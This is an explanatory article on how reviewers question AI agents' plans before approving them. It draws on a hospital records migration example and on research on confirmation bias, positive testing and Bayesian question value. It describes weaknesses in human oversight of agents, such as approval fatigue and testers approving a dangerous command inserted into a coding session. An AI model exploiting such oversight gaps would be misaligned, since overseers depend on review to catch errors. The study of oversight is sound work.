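# Confirmatory Questioning by Reviewers of Proposals

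## Reviewing a plan by asking questions about it

Many organisations separate writing a plan from approving it. For example, an engineer proposes a repair and a site manager signs it off, or a research team drafts a protocol and an ethics board approves it or sends it back. The planner writes the proposal, and the reviewer decides whether it goes ahead. The planner can also be an AI agent, a system that takes a goal from a user, works out the steps and carries them out with software tools. Reviewers can often question the planner before deciding. Confirmatory questioning happens when a reviewer already expects to approve the plan and asks questions whose answers will probably support that expectation.

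### A weekend move at a hospital

An AI agent proposes to move a hospital's appointment records from an old scheduling system to a new one over a weekend, and a manager has to approve the plan. In a one-page summary, the agent gives the timetable: stop new bookings on Friday evening, copy the records overnight, check the copy on Saturday, and have the clinics on the new system by Monday morning. It also reports that a trial copy went well and that the two systems held the same number of records afterwards. After reading the summary, the manager leans toward approving because the old system is slow and the plan looks sensible. Before deciding, she can ask the agent whatever she likes.

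Whether the plan is sound could depend on a detail. Suppose the old system stores a repeating appointment as one record with a rule attached. A patient who comes in for dialysis three times a week for twelve weeks then has one record for all 36 sessions. The plan works if the copying step carries over both the record and the rule. If it drops the rule, the new system shows only one session, but the record counts still match. The agent could write the same summary in both cases, and in good faith, because it may never have looked at repeating appointments.

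A manager who had only the summary would be doing a static review, which means judging a fixed document with no chance to ask about it. The author of such a document chooses what to leave out, and a reader can't easily tell a harmless omission from a serious one. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives the example of a paper reporting that researchers "cleaned the data". That phrase can hide consequential judgments about which measurements counted as errors, and "The trial copy went well" can hide judgments in the same way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the exact values that the agent passes to a command. A dropped repetition rule could easily be a mistake at that level.

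Giving the manager everything isn't an easy fix. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating AI agents had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. The log for a hospital's records would presumably be much longer.

In an interactive review, the manager can choose what to ask the planner. Someone who had worked on a dialysis ward might ask within a minute about repeating appointments. But the manager can only ask about what she thinks of. If she doesn't know that the old system stores repetitions as rules, she will miss the same thing the planner did.

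Questions in an interactive review are meant to uncover weaknesses that the summary omits, but they may miss them. For example, the manager might ask whether there is a backup and whether the clinics know the timetable. The agent answers yes to both, truthfully and in detail, and she approves the plan with more confidence than she had before. Neither question was about the dialysis patients, so her approval is no more likely to be right than it was when she finished reading. The transcript of her questions still makes the plan look carefully reviewed.

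People checking an agent's work can become more confident without becoming more accurate, though the best illustration here is a small study that involved no questioning. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. Each person judged four answers using the agent's ordinary record of its steps and four using a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Correct judgments rose only from 35 to 37 out of 48 with the new display. But when people wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.82 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. There were only eleven wrong acceptances under each display, and the statistical uncertainty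 is wide enough that the true difference in confidence could be almost zero.

The participants were also reviewing finished work, not plans, and the researchers had switched off the agent's chat function (three of the twelve said they would have liked to question it). In an earlier study in the same paper, again with twelve people, participants who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process looked reasonable, which hints at the mechanism. One of them wrote, "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The hospital manager is in much the same position before she asks anything.

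### Confirmation bias

The worry about reassuring questions rests largely on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) explains that people with this bias build a one-sided case much as a defence lawyer does, but unintentionally and usually without noticing. Wanting a belief to be true strengthens the bias, but Nickerson reports the same one-sidedness in laboratory puzzles where people had no reason to care about the answer. The manager's questions can therefore be one-sided even if she is neither lazy nor keen on the new system.

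The bias can enter at the search for evidence, at its interpretation, or in memory.

Search concerns which evidence a person looks for. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes how clinicians who have a diagnosis in mind ask the questions and order the tests that would confirm it, and neglect the alternatives. *When the source is a bot* (2026) gives a more everyday example. A participant had to decide whether disposable bamboo utensils or recyclable plastic ones were better for the environment. He already believed that people should use only reusable ones, and he ended up searching Google for "bamboo utensils disadvantages". Sixteen participants showed confirmation bias with both Google and the chatbot Bing-Chat, so being able to converse with the source didn't eliminate it. In the hospital case, whether repeating appointments come up at all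 depends on search.

Interpretation is what a person makes of the evidence once they have it. Suppose the agent answers, "I expect no data loss." A manager who leans toward approval may take this to mean that the agent checked and found none, while a sceptic may take it to mean that nobody has checked. Nickerson cites experiments by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether it bore on a theory they favoured or one they didn't.

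When Kuhn's participants later had to recall their theories and the evidence, they also tended to remember the two as fitting together better than they had. Some misremembered the evidence, and others misremembered the theory. Similarly, by Friday the manager may recall that the agent "tested the appointments", when it only counted records.

These are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not fix the others. A transcript of the conversation would help the manager remember what was said, but it wouldn't help with a question she never asked.

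### Confirmatory, disconfirming and diagnostic questions

A confirmatory question is one that a reviewer chooses or words so that the answer will probably support what she already believes. An example is "Did the number of records match in the trial copy?" The manager expects a yes because the summary strongly implies it, and she will get one whether or not the repetition rules survived.

A disconfirming question is one the planner would probably answer badly if the plan were flawed. The manager might ask, "Which appointments are most likely to go missing, and how would we find out before Monday?" An agent that never examined repeating appointments will struggle to give a specific answer or, better still, will go and check them.

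A question is diagnostic if its likely answer differs between a sound plan and a flawed one. For example, a reviewer might ask, "Take a patient with dialysis three times a week for the next twelve weeks. How many of her sessions appear in the trial copy?" The answer is 36 if the plan is sound and 1 if the copying step drops the rule. Nickerson similarly defines diagnostic evidence as evidence that fits one hypothesis and fits the rival hypothesis less well or not at all. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an answer if the plan is sound divided by its probability if the plan is flawed.

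These labels overlap, and a question that sounds tough may be useless. "Can you guarantee that nothing will go wrong?" would embarrass an honest author of a good plan as much as the author of a bad one, so the manager learns very little from the answer. She might instead ask whether the repeating appointments transferred in the trial, expecting to hear that they did. That question is confirmatory in spirit, but it is also diagnostic if the agent checks before answering and reports what it finds. Checking a plan where one expects it to succeed, which psychologists call a positive test, is therefore not a mistake in itself.

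### Why reviewers lean toward approval

It is reasonable for a manager to start out inclined to approve. Planners tend to drop their worst ideas before anyone else sees them, so most proposals that reach a reviewer look reasonable, and many are. Rejection also causes delay, because the hospital keeps its slow system for another month while someone writes a new plan. If the same agent has already produced nineteen sound plans, the manager has good reason to expect the twentieth to be sound, but that expectation can also make the manager complacent. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting failures and so miss them.

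People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes. The manager read the agent's summary first. Most reviewers do the same, because they usually learn from the proposal that there is a decision to make.

### Approving AI agents' plans today

Plan previews are now a standard part of AI agent interfaces, according to Passi and Singh. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a "plan mode" in which it reads the user's files and writes a plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the agent normally cannot edit those files until the user approves. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, lets users rewrite the plan before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*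 (2026) gives the reason for approving plans rather than single steps: agents take too many steps for people to approve each one, so human decisions have to come at defined points, which should depend on how risky and how reversible an action is.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. So people who review plans do push back. The share of plans they judge unsound is probably lower than 39%, though, because the only way to refuse a plan is to choose "No, keep planning" and then say what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants one more test may choose the same option as someone who thinks the whole idea is a mistake. The figure also doesn't measure whether users rejected the right plans.

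This has been tested for single actions. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these prompts with an automated check. But low stakes don't obviously explain the decline within a session. That looks more like what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It also found that software practitioners adjust how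 closely they oversee agents according to risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. A manager with one large hospital plan to review is better placed to pay close attention than a programmer answering the fiftieth prompt of the day.

Some users already question their agents about plans. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers drafted plans with their agents and challenged the agents before letting them write code. One said he asks questions such as "Is this right?" and "why do you think we need two classes?" The interviews don't show how often the answers expose a flaw.

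Those answers matter a lot because several of the developers judged the work by its plan. If the plan looked good, they assumed that the agent had followed it, and they read the resulting code less closely. The developer who asked about the two classes also admitted that he can only ask such questions about things he understands. When an agent uses a programming library in a way he can't judge, he usually has to trust the agent: "I never used it, so yes you are right!"

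## Testing a plan where it is expected to work

By asking about the backup and the timetable, the hospital manager was checking parts of the plan she already expected to be fine. Psychologists have studied this habit since 1960, often with a three-number puzzle that became a well-known demonstration of confirmation bias. But the puzzle is easy to misapply to plans, because people who fail it make nearly the opposite mistake from the one a reviewer has to worry about.

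### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers ("triples"), with a reason for each, and after each one he told them whether it fit. They could try as many triples as they liked, and he asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Anyone who announced a wrong rule could continue until the session reached 45 minutes. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

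One first-year student began with 8, 10, 12 and gave her reason as "two added each time". The triple conformed to Wason's rule, as did her next three: 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. She then announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time, and Wason told her she was wrong.

Her triples could not have exposed the error. Any three numbers that go up by two also go up, so Wason had to answer yes whether the rule was hers or his. The triple 2, 4, 7 would have shown that her rule was wrong, because it breaks her rule but conforms to his. A "no" wouldn't necessarily have helped, either. If she had tried 6, 4, 2, Wason would have said no, because that triple breaks both rules.

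She then tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. After 3, 10, 17 and 0, 3, 6, she announced that the gaps between neighbouring numbers are equal, which is almost the same rule in different words. Her next rule, always adding the same number, was another variation. She finally tried 1, 4, 9, where the gaps differ, and got the right answer after 17 minutes.

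Only six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. They had tried an average of eight triples by then, compared with fewer than four for the 22 whose first rule was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no triples that conflicted with any of the reasons they had given. But ten of the 22 got the rule right on their second announcement, so being told they were wrong seems to have helped. Wason points out that real life has no experimenter to tell people this. The hospital manager would find out she was wrong on Monday morning, when the dialysis patients turned up without appointments.

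Wason's count of confirming triples may overstate the problem. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, argue that some triples that look confirming are really tests of an alternative. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers" might suppose instead that it is "odd numbers" and try 3, 5, 7. An observer who saw only that the triple fitted the latest guess would count it as confirming, although a yes would refute the original idea. Farris and Revlin also found that undergraduates consistently looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but did so less directly when they also had to come up with it. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, who assess other people's plans, although they still have to work out where a plan might not work.

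### When a positive test can expose an error

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that Wason's students failed because of how their guess happened to relate to the true rule. Let H be the set of cases that fit the hypothesis and T the set that fit the true rule. In the number task, H might be all triples that increase by two, while T is all triples that increase. A positive test examines a case inside H, and a negative test examines a case outside it.

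H can include cases that don't belong to T, which only positive tests can reveal, and it can omit cases that do belong, which only negative tests can reveal. The table shows what each kind of test can do for someone who suspects the rule is "increasing by two".

| How H relates to T | A true rule that would produce this | Can a positive test expose the error? | Can a negative test? |
|---|---|---|---|
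| H lies inside T | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 |
| H and T partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 | Yes: 4, 6, 2 |
| T lies inside H | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 | No |
| H and T share no cases | None, because 2, 4, 6 fits both | Yes, every time | Sometimes |
| H and T are the same | Increasing by two | There is no error | There is no error |

Wason built his task so that every case covered by the hypothesis would also fit the true rule. In that situation, looking for disconfirming evidence is the same as testing cases that the hypothesis excludes. Klayman and Ha argue that people have confused the two ever since. The aim should be to test the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, which are often cases it covers.

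People usually don't know which row of the table they are in, so Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Suppose 10% of a population will develop a disease, and a doctor's list of risk factors also picks out 10%, but three in ten of the people it picks out will not develop the disease. A positive test, which follows up someone the list picks out, exposes an error 30% of the time. The list wrongly picks out 3% of the population, so it must also miss 3% who will develop the disease, because the two groups are the same size. A negative test follows up someone from the 90% whom the doctor considers safe, and it finds one of those missed cases only 3.3% of the time.

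In general, if T makes up a share p of all cases and H is about the same size, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose an error as a negative one. This ratio is nine in the disease example and greater than one whenever T covers less than half of all cases. Klayman and Ha think most hypotheses people test in real life are about such minorities.

### Which conditions the reviewer asks about

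Let H be the set of conditions in which the reviewer believes a plan works, and T the set in which it actually works. In the hospital case, a condition might be an ordinary single appointment, a repeating appointment, or one that two clinics share. If H includes a condition outside T, the plan fails in a condition the manager believes is safe, and patients miss their treatment.

The manager can find such a failure only with a positive test. Asking how many of a dialysis patient's 36 sessions appear in the trial copy is a positive test, because she expects to find all of them. A negative test would look at a condition in which she already thinks the plan fails, such as an X-ray department that keeps its appointments on paper. She might learn that the plan could have handled that department, which would be useful but wouldn't help the dialysis patients.

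A reviewer who wrongly approves a plan has a hypothesis that is too broad, unlike Wason's students, whose hypothesis was too narrow. Reviewers can also be too pessimistic and reject good plans, but this is less likely the more they lean toward approval. It would therefore be odd to tell a reviewer who leans that way to stop checking the plan under conditions where she expects it to work, though it matters which of those conditions she picks.

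Suppose the manager believes that the plan is safe in 1,000 conditions, but it fails in 20 of them. Two of the failures are among the 900 familiar conditions, and the other 18 are among the 100 unusual ones. She asks ten questions, each about one condition drawn at random, with repeats allowed, and the answer always reveals a failure if there is one. If the plan fails in a share f of the conditions she draws from, her chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^10.

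| Conditions she draws from | Share that fail | Chance that ten questions find a failure | Questions needed for an 86% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ones only | 2 in 900 | 2% | About 890 |
| All 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 | 18% | About 98 |
| Unusual ones only | 18 in 100 | 86% | 10 |

The manager believes the plan works in all 1,000 conditions, so every question in this table is a positive test. But her chance of finding a failure ranges from 2% to 86%.

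In practice she won't know where the failures are, but asking about unusual conditions is fairly safe. If the failures were spread evenly, she would have an 18% chance, the same as with any other choice. If she instead asked five questions of each kind in the original example, she would have a 63% chance. Asking about unusual conditions does worse only if they have fewer failures than familiar ones, which could happen if the planner took special care with the awkward cases. The table also counts conditions, not patients. A failure in a familiar condition could affect far more people, so a question or two about ordinary appointments is still worthwhile.

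The manager may also read too much into the answers. If she asks ten questions about familiar conditions, she has a 98% chance of hearing only good news, even though the plan fails in 20 places. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, argues that positive testing doesn't by itself make people overconfident. A person who allows for how she chose her tests can still draw the right conclusion. Wason's students went wrong by treating a run of yeses as strong evidence without noticing that other rules also fit their triples. A manager who knows that she asked only about familiar conditions should feel almost no surer than before.

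She can also start from failures. Klayman and Ha describe tests that take a case known to lie outside T and check whether the hypothesis wrongly includes it. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 conditions the manager believes safe, there are 30 in which she rightly expects the plan to fail. The plan then fails in 50 conditions in total, and she is wrong about 20 of them. A condition drawn at random from those 50 would expose a mistake in her beliefs 40% of the time, compared with 2% for one drawn at random from those she believes safe. Failures are hard to find before the plan has run, but another hospital that has already stopped using the same scheduling system might be able to supply one.

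### What software testers choose to check

Experiments on software testing give a better idea than number puzzles of which conditions people choose to test. A software tester usually has a specification, which describes what the program should do, and has to choose inputs to try. A reviewer with a proposal is in a similar position.

In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) ran two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software. The participants tended to test only the features that the specification explicitly described. Greater expertise and fuller specifications partly reduced this tendency, though only one of the experiments supported the effect of fuller specifications. The more expert testers were senior and graduate students in computer science, so the experiments don't show how much a long career in testing would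 help.

A follow-up by Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found the same bias in every condition. Expertise and fuller specifications again reduced the bias somewhat, and in some cases it was stronger when the program contained errors. In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and the specification seemed to drive their ideas about what to check.

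*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, a 2005 review by the same group (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues), reports a ratio of about four to one between tests designed to show that the program works and tests that challenge it. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still showed the bias.

These researchers use "positive test" more narrowly than Klayman and Ha do. Suppose a tester types letters into a phone number field, expecting the program to reject them properly. These researchers would call that a challenging test, but Klayman and Ha would call it a positive one because the tester expects the program to behave correctly. The four-to-one ratio therefore mostly reflects which cases within H people choose, which makes it more relevant to plans than Wason's results are. If the hospital manager divided her ten questions in the same ratio,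 with eight about familiar conditions and two about unusual ones, her chance of finding a failure would be 34%.

Novices may be even more one-sided in their testing. *How do students test software units?* (2021) describes research by Edwards in which almost all students tested only the default scenario, which programmers call the "happy path". It also suggests that students without an explicit specification assume one that allows only ideal input.

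The hospital agent's one-page summary could have the same effect as a specification, because the manager is most likely to think of questions about the topics it mentions. A longer summary might help a little, as fuller specifications seem to have done, but it can only list conditions the planner has thought of.

People may also stop looking once they have found one way for a plan to succeed. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether specifications written in formal logic were valid. They tended to say yes whether or not that was correct, and they made especially many errors when a specification allowed the blue side to lose. The researchers suspect that participants looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all the plans the specification allowed. That explanation is tentative, but it would also fit a manager who approves because they can picture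 the weekend going smoothly.

### When positive testing is the rational choice

Navarro and Perfors (2011) went further than Klayman and Ha and showed mathematically, in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, that positive testing can be close to the best strategy available. They treat Wason's task as a version of twenty questions. The learner has many candidate rules, and each answer eliminates those that predicted a different answer. The best question splits the remaining candidates evenly, because either answer then eliminates half of them. If only 1% of the candidates predict a yes, the learner will almost always hear no and eliminate just that 1%.

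Most rules that people think of are sparse, meaning that they cover less than half of the possible cases. Few animals are dogs, for example, and few triples are consecutive even numbers. Most candidate rules will therefore predict a no for a triple chosen at random, so the answer will probably eliminate very few of them. A learner who could list every candidate would look for a triple that splits them evenly, but people can hold only a few in mind. Choosing a triple that those few rules cover raises the number of candidates that predict a yes, which brings the split closer to even. Navarro and Perfors show that this reasoning holds even if the rules have exceptions.

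They also explain why people's rules tend to be sparse. Members of a good category resemble each other more than they resemble everything else, and small groups like that are easier to find than large ones. For example, mother, father, daughter and son make a good category of relatives, but all other relatives together do not.

Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, prove a similar result for hypotheses that each make a single prediction about the next event in a sequence. If someone's hypothesis predicts that the next number is 8, checking whether it is 8 will catch every outcome that would refute the hypothesis, while checking whether it is 9 will catch only one. The proof covers both the chance of refuting the current hypothesis and the expected information from a test. It assumes that people make predictions in line with Bayesian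 inference, the standard mathematical rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and that they test the hypothesis they find most probable. Four experiments supported those assumptions.

The chapter *Search for Invariance* defends positive testing on more practical grounds, as a way of learning what one can rely on. If a piece of ice shatters when it hits a hard surface, dropping more ice on similar surfaces shows whether and when that will happen again. A reviewer similarly wants to know whether and when a plan will work, but she won't find out by repeating the test only in the easiest circumstances.

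The mathematical results don't apply straightforwardly to a reviewer who is looking for rare failures. Her belief is far from sparse, since it covers 1,000 conditions and the plan works in 980 of them. Nearly every plausible view about where the plan works includes ordinary single appointments, so when the agent confirms that those transfer correctly, it eliminates almost none of the views. By Navarro and Perfors' standard, she should ask about conditions on which the plausible views disagree, such as repeating appointments. The proof by Austerweil and Griffiths doesn't help her choose a condition, because it concerns which outcome to check for, and a manager who believes in the plan predicts success whatever condition she asks about.

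But hypotheses about where the plan *fails* are sparse, meaning that each covers only a few conditions. Examples are "it loses repeating appointments" and "it duplicates appointments that two clinics share". If the manager adopts one of these, a positive test means asking about the condition where she suspects trouble. Klayman and Ha note that when one outcome is common enough, people tend to switch to hypotheses about the rarer one anyway. For example, if 80% of a population had some disease, researchers would probably try to explain immunity.

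Such a switch helped a great deal in an experiment by Tweney and colleagues, which Klayman and Ha describe. The researchers kept Wason's rule but called each triple that fitted it "DAX" and every other triple "MED", instead of saying that a triple did or didn't conform. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the puzzle much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for examples of each, so their search for MED triples led them to test triples that didn't fit their first guess.

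All of this assumes that whoever answers the questions knows the truth. Wason knew his own rule, but an agent that never examined repeating appointments may not know whether the copy preserved them. Navarro and Perfors allow for some wrong answers but assume the errors are random. A planner's errors are more likely to cluster in the conditions it never examined, which are the ones the manager most needs to ask about.

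## How much an answer can tell the reviewer

When the hospital manager asks about unusual conditions, she is checking the part of the plan where failures are most likely, but she may still learn very little from the answers. If she asks how many of a dialysis patient's sessions appear in the trial copy, an accurate answer will show whether the repetition rules were preserved. With most questions, some flawed plans would produce the same answer as sound ones, so she has to decide how much the answer should change her opinion of the plan.

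### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and it is easiest to apply to odds. The odds that a plan is sound are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed, so a manager who is 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1. When she hears an answer, she multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

P(sound | answer) / P(flawed | answer) = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [P(answer | sound) / P(answer | flawed)]

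The vertical bar means "given", and the last bracket is the likelihood ratio. An answer with a ratio of 1 is equally probable whether the plan is sound or flawed, so it does not change the odds.

Suppose the manager starts out 80% confident that the plan is sound and is considering two questions. Question A is "Is there a rollback step?", meaning a way to return to the old system if the new one fails. Most planners include one out of habit, so suppose the answer is yes for 95% of sound plans and 85% of flawed ones. Question B is "What happens if the backup fails halfway?" A planner who hasn't thought about failures will struggle to answer, so suppose the manager would get a good answer for 90% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much more one reasonable question can reveal than another.

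| Question and answer | Chance of hearing it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 93% | 0.95 / 0.85 = 1.12 | 82% |
| A: no | 7% | 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 | 57% |
| B: good answer | 78% | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | 92% |
| B: poor answer | 22% | 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14 | 36% |

For example, a good answer to B multiplies her odds by 3, from 4:1 to 12:1, which is a probability of 92%.

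If she weights each confidence level in the table by her chance of reaching it, the average is 80% for both questions, as Bayes' rule guarantees. She can't expect a question to make her more confident on average, because any chance of a rise has to be balanced by a chance of a fall. So if she is almost certain to hear a reassuring answer, it should reassure her only slightly.

### Expected information gain

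To compare the questions before asking either, she can work out how much uncertainty each would remove on average. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For a belief p that the plan is sound, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A reviewer's uncertainty about whether a claim is true, measured as entropy, is 1 bit when she gives the claim a 50% chance, 0.722 bits at 80%, and 0 when she is certain either way. The expected information gain of a question is her current uncertainty minus her average uncertainty after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

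After question A, her uncertainty would be 0.686 bits if she heard yes and 0.985 bits if she heard no. A no would leave her less certain than before because it would move her closer to 50%. The weighted average is 0.707 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.015 bits. For question B, the figures are 0.391 and 0.946 bits, with a weighted average of 0.513, so the expected gain is about 0.21 bits. Question B is about 14 times as informative as question A.

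Psychologists have also used other measures, such as the expected likelihood ratio in Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*. This measure averages the likelihood ratios of the possible answers after inverting any ratio below 1. A useless question would score 1, while question A scores 1.25 and question B scores 3.88.

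### Answers that can't change the decision

The manager is also asking questions to help her decide whether to approve or reject the plan. Suppose she approves any plan she thinks is more than 50% likely to be sound. She would approve this one without asking anything. Question A can't change that decision, because her estimate after hearing the answer would be either 82% or 57%.

At odds of 4 to 1, only an answer with a likelihood ratio below one quarter can bring the reviewer under the threshold. A no to question A has a ratio of one third, which is too weak. A poor answer to question B has a ratio of one seventh, which would take her down to 36%, and she would reject the plan.

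Of 100 plans like this one, 80 would be sound and 20 flawed. A manager who asks question A approves all 100, so she makes 20 mistakes. If she asks question B instead, she approves only six of the flawed plans but rejects eight of the sound ones, so she makes 14.

A threshold of 50% makes sense only if approving a flawed plan is about as bad as rejecting a sound one. When patients could miss dialysis, she might want to be 90% confident. She then wouldn't approve the plan at the outset or after a yes to question A, but she would after a good answer to question B. Question A does matter for some thresholds. If she needed to be 60% confident, for example, a no would lead her to reject the plan.

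### Ten weak questions and one strong one

A reviewer has to ask many weak questions to learn as much as she would from one strong question. Suppose the manager asks ten questions like A and hears yes every time. If the answers are independent, she can multiply their likelihood ratios, and (0.95/0.85)^10 is 3.04. One good answer to question B has a ratio of 3, so the ten yeses provide about as much evidence but would take up far more of a transcript. A single no has a ratio of one third, so it would cancel all ten yeses.

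Independence here means that among sound plans, and separately among flawed ones, the answer to one question doesn't help to predict the answer to another. This is a strong assumption for questions about the same document. The agent may have copied its rollback step, its backup and its timetable for telling the clinics from one standard template. If every plan that uses the template gets ten yeses and every other plan gets ten noes, the ten yeses provide no more evidence than the first alone, and the manager's confidence in the plan should be 82%. If she treats the answers as independent, it will be 92%.

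### Snyder and Swann's interviews

Social psychologists have argued since the late 1970s over whether people tend to ask weak questions like A. The argument began with *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978), which reports four investigations where women at the University of Minnesota prepared to interview a stranger.

In the first experiment, half of the 58 women had to find out whether the stranger was an extravert, and the other half whether the stranger was an introvert. Each woman read a description of that personality type and then chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Eleven of the 26 were questions people would typically ask someone they already knew to be an extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Ten were suited to a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?" The other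 five were neutral. Women testing for extraversion chose more of the extravert questions, and women testing for introversion chose more of the introvert ones. It made no noticeable difference whether they had heard that a personality test supported the description or had no reason to believe it.

In the second investigation, 40 interviewers actually held the interviews, each asking another student their 12 questions over headphones. Twelve judges who didn't know what the interviewers were testing then listened to recordings of some of the answers, without the questions. They rated the students tested for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than those tested for introversion. The students' answers seemed to support whichever description their interviewer was testing.

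In the third investigation, 30 women tested the stranger for extraversion after learning that she belonged to a sorority in which either 23 or 7 of the 30 members were extraverts. Snyder and Swann concluded that the proportion of extraverts didn't matter either. In the fourth, the researchers offered $25 for the set of questions that would reveal the most, and the 30 women chose in the same one-sided way. Only two picked equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and the researchers tossed a coin to decide which of them won the prize.

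These results would be discouraging for a reviewer, because they suggest that people seek confirmation even when they doubt the hypothesis and money depends on the quality of their questions. But the list of questions limited the participants' choices. They had to pick 12 and only five were neutral, so at least seven had to be questions that suited someone already known to be an extravert or an introvert.

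Such questions also have likelihood ratios close to 1. Almost anyone can think of a way to liven up a party, so the answer is weak evidence of whether the speaker is an extravert. In the doctoral thesis *Confirmation Bias and the Testing of Hypotheses about other People*, Burchell (1986) reports Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom's argument that an interviewer who understands that everyone would give such an answer will not change her mind when she hears it. They argue that she goes wrong only if she takes the answer as evidence, which is a mistake in interpreting answers rather than in choosing questions.

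The judges in the second investigation could hardly have avoided this mistake, since they never heard the questions. The interviewers could have avoided it, but Snyder and Swann didn't record the interviewers' conclusions. Snyder and Swann cite other work by Swann in which people did consider their hypotheses confirmed. Burchell disputes that work. In his experiments, the interviewers judged the other person fairly accurately, whichever hypothesis they were testing. The 1978 interviews therefore show that one-sided questions can produce one-sided answers, but not that the person asking will believe those answers.

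Burchell also reanalysed the third investigation by comparing the two sorority groups directly. Women who thought extraversion was likely chose an average of 6.9 extravert questions, and those who thought it unlikely chose 6.1. The difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone, but it suggests that expectations may have mattered a little after all.

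### People prefer diagnostic questions when they can see which ones they are

The main reply came from the psychologists Trope and Bassok, who set out to separate the desire for a confirming answer from the desire for an informative one. Snyder and Swann's list had mixed the two. In Trope and Bassok's 1982 experiments, which Burchell describes, participants had to judge from a person's handwriting whether that person was an intuitive or an analytic thinker. Bar charts showed how common each of eight handwriting features was in the two groups. One might show, for instance, that 78% of intuitive thinkers had an uneven margin but only 20% of analytic thinkers did. Participants then rated how much they wanted to know about each feature. They were slightly more interested in features that their hypothesis predicted, but they cared far more about how much the two groups differed on a feature.

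Skov and Sherman reached a similar conclusion in 1986 with imaginary creatures called Gloms and Fizos. Participants had to work out which kind of creature they had met by asking about two of 12 features. They had a list of how common each feature was in each kind. The table gives four features from a version of the task reproduced by McKenzie and also by Doherty and colleagues. The last two columns show how confident someone who started at 50% should be that the creature is a Glom.

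| Feature | Gloms | Fizos | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurgles a lot | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Wears hula hoops | 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Exhales fire | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Has gills | 68% | 72% | 49% | 53% |

Participants strongly preferred features like the first three to features like gills, which told them almost nothing. When they had to choose between an informative question whose answer would probably count against their hypothesis and an uninformative one whose answer would probably support it, they nearly always chose the informative one.

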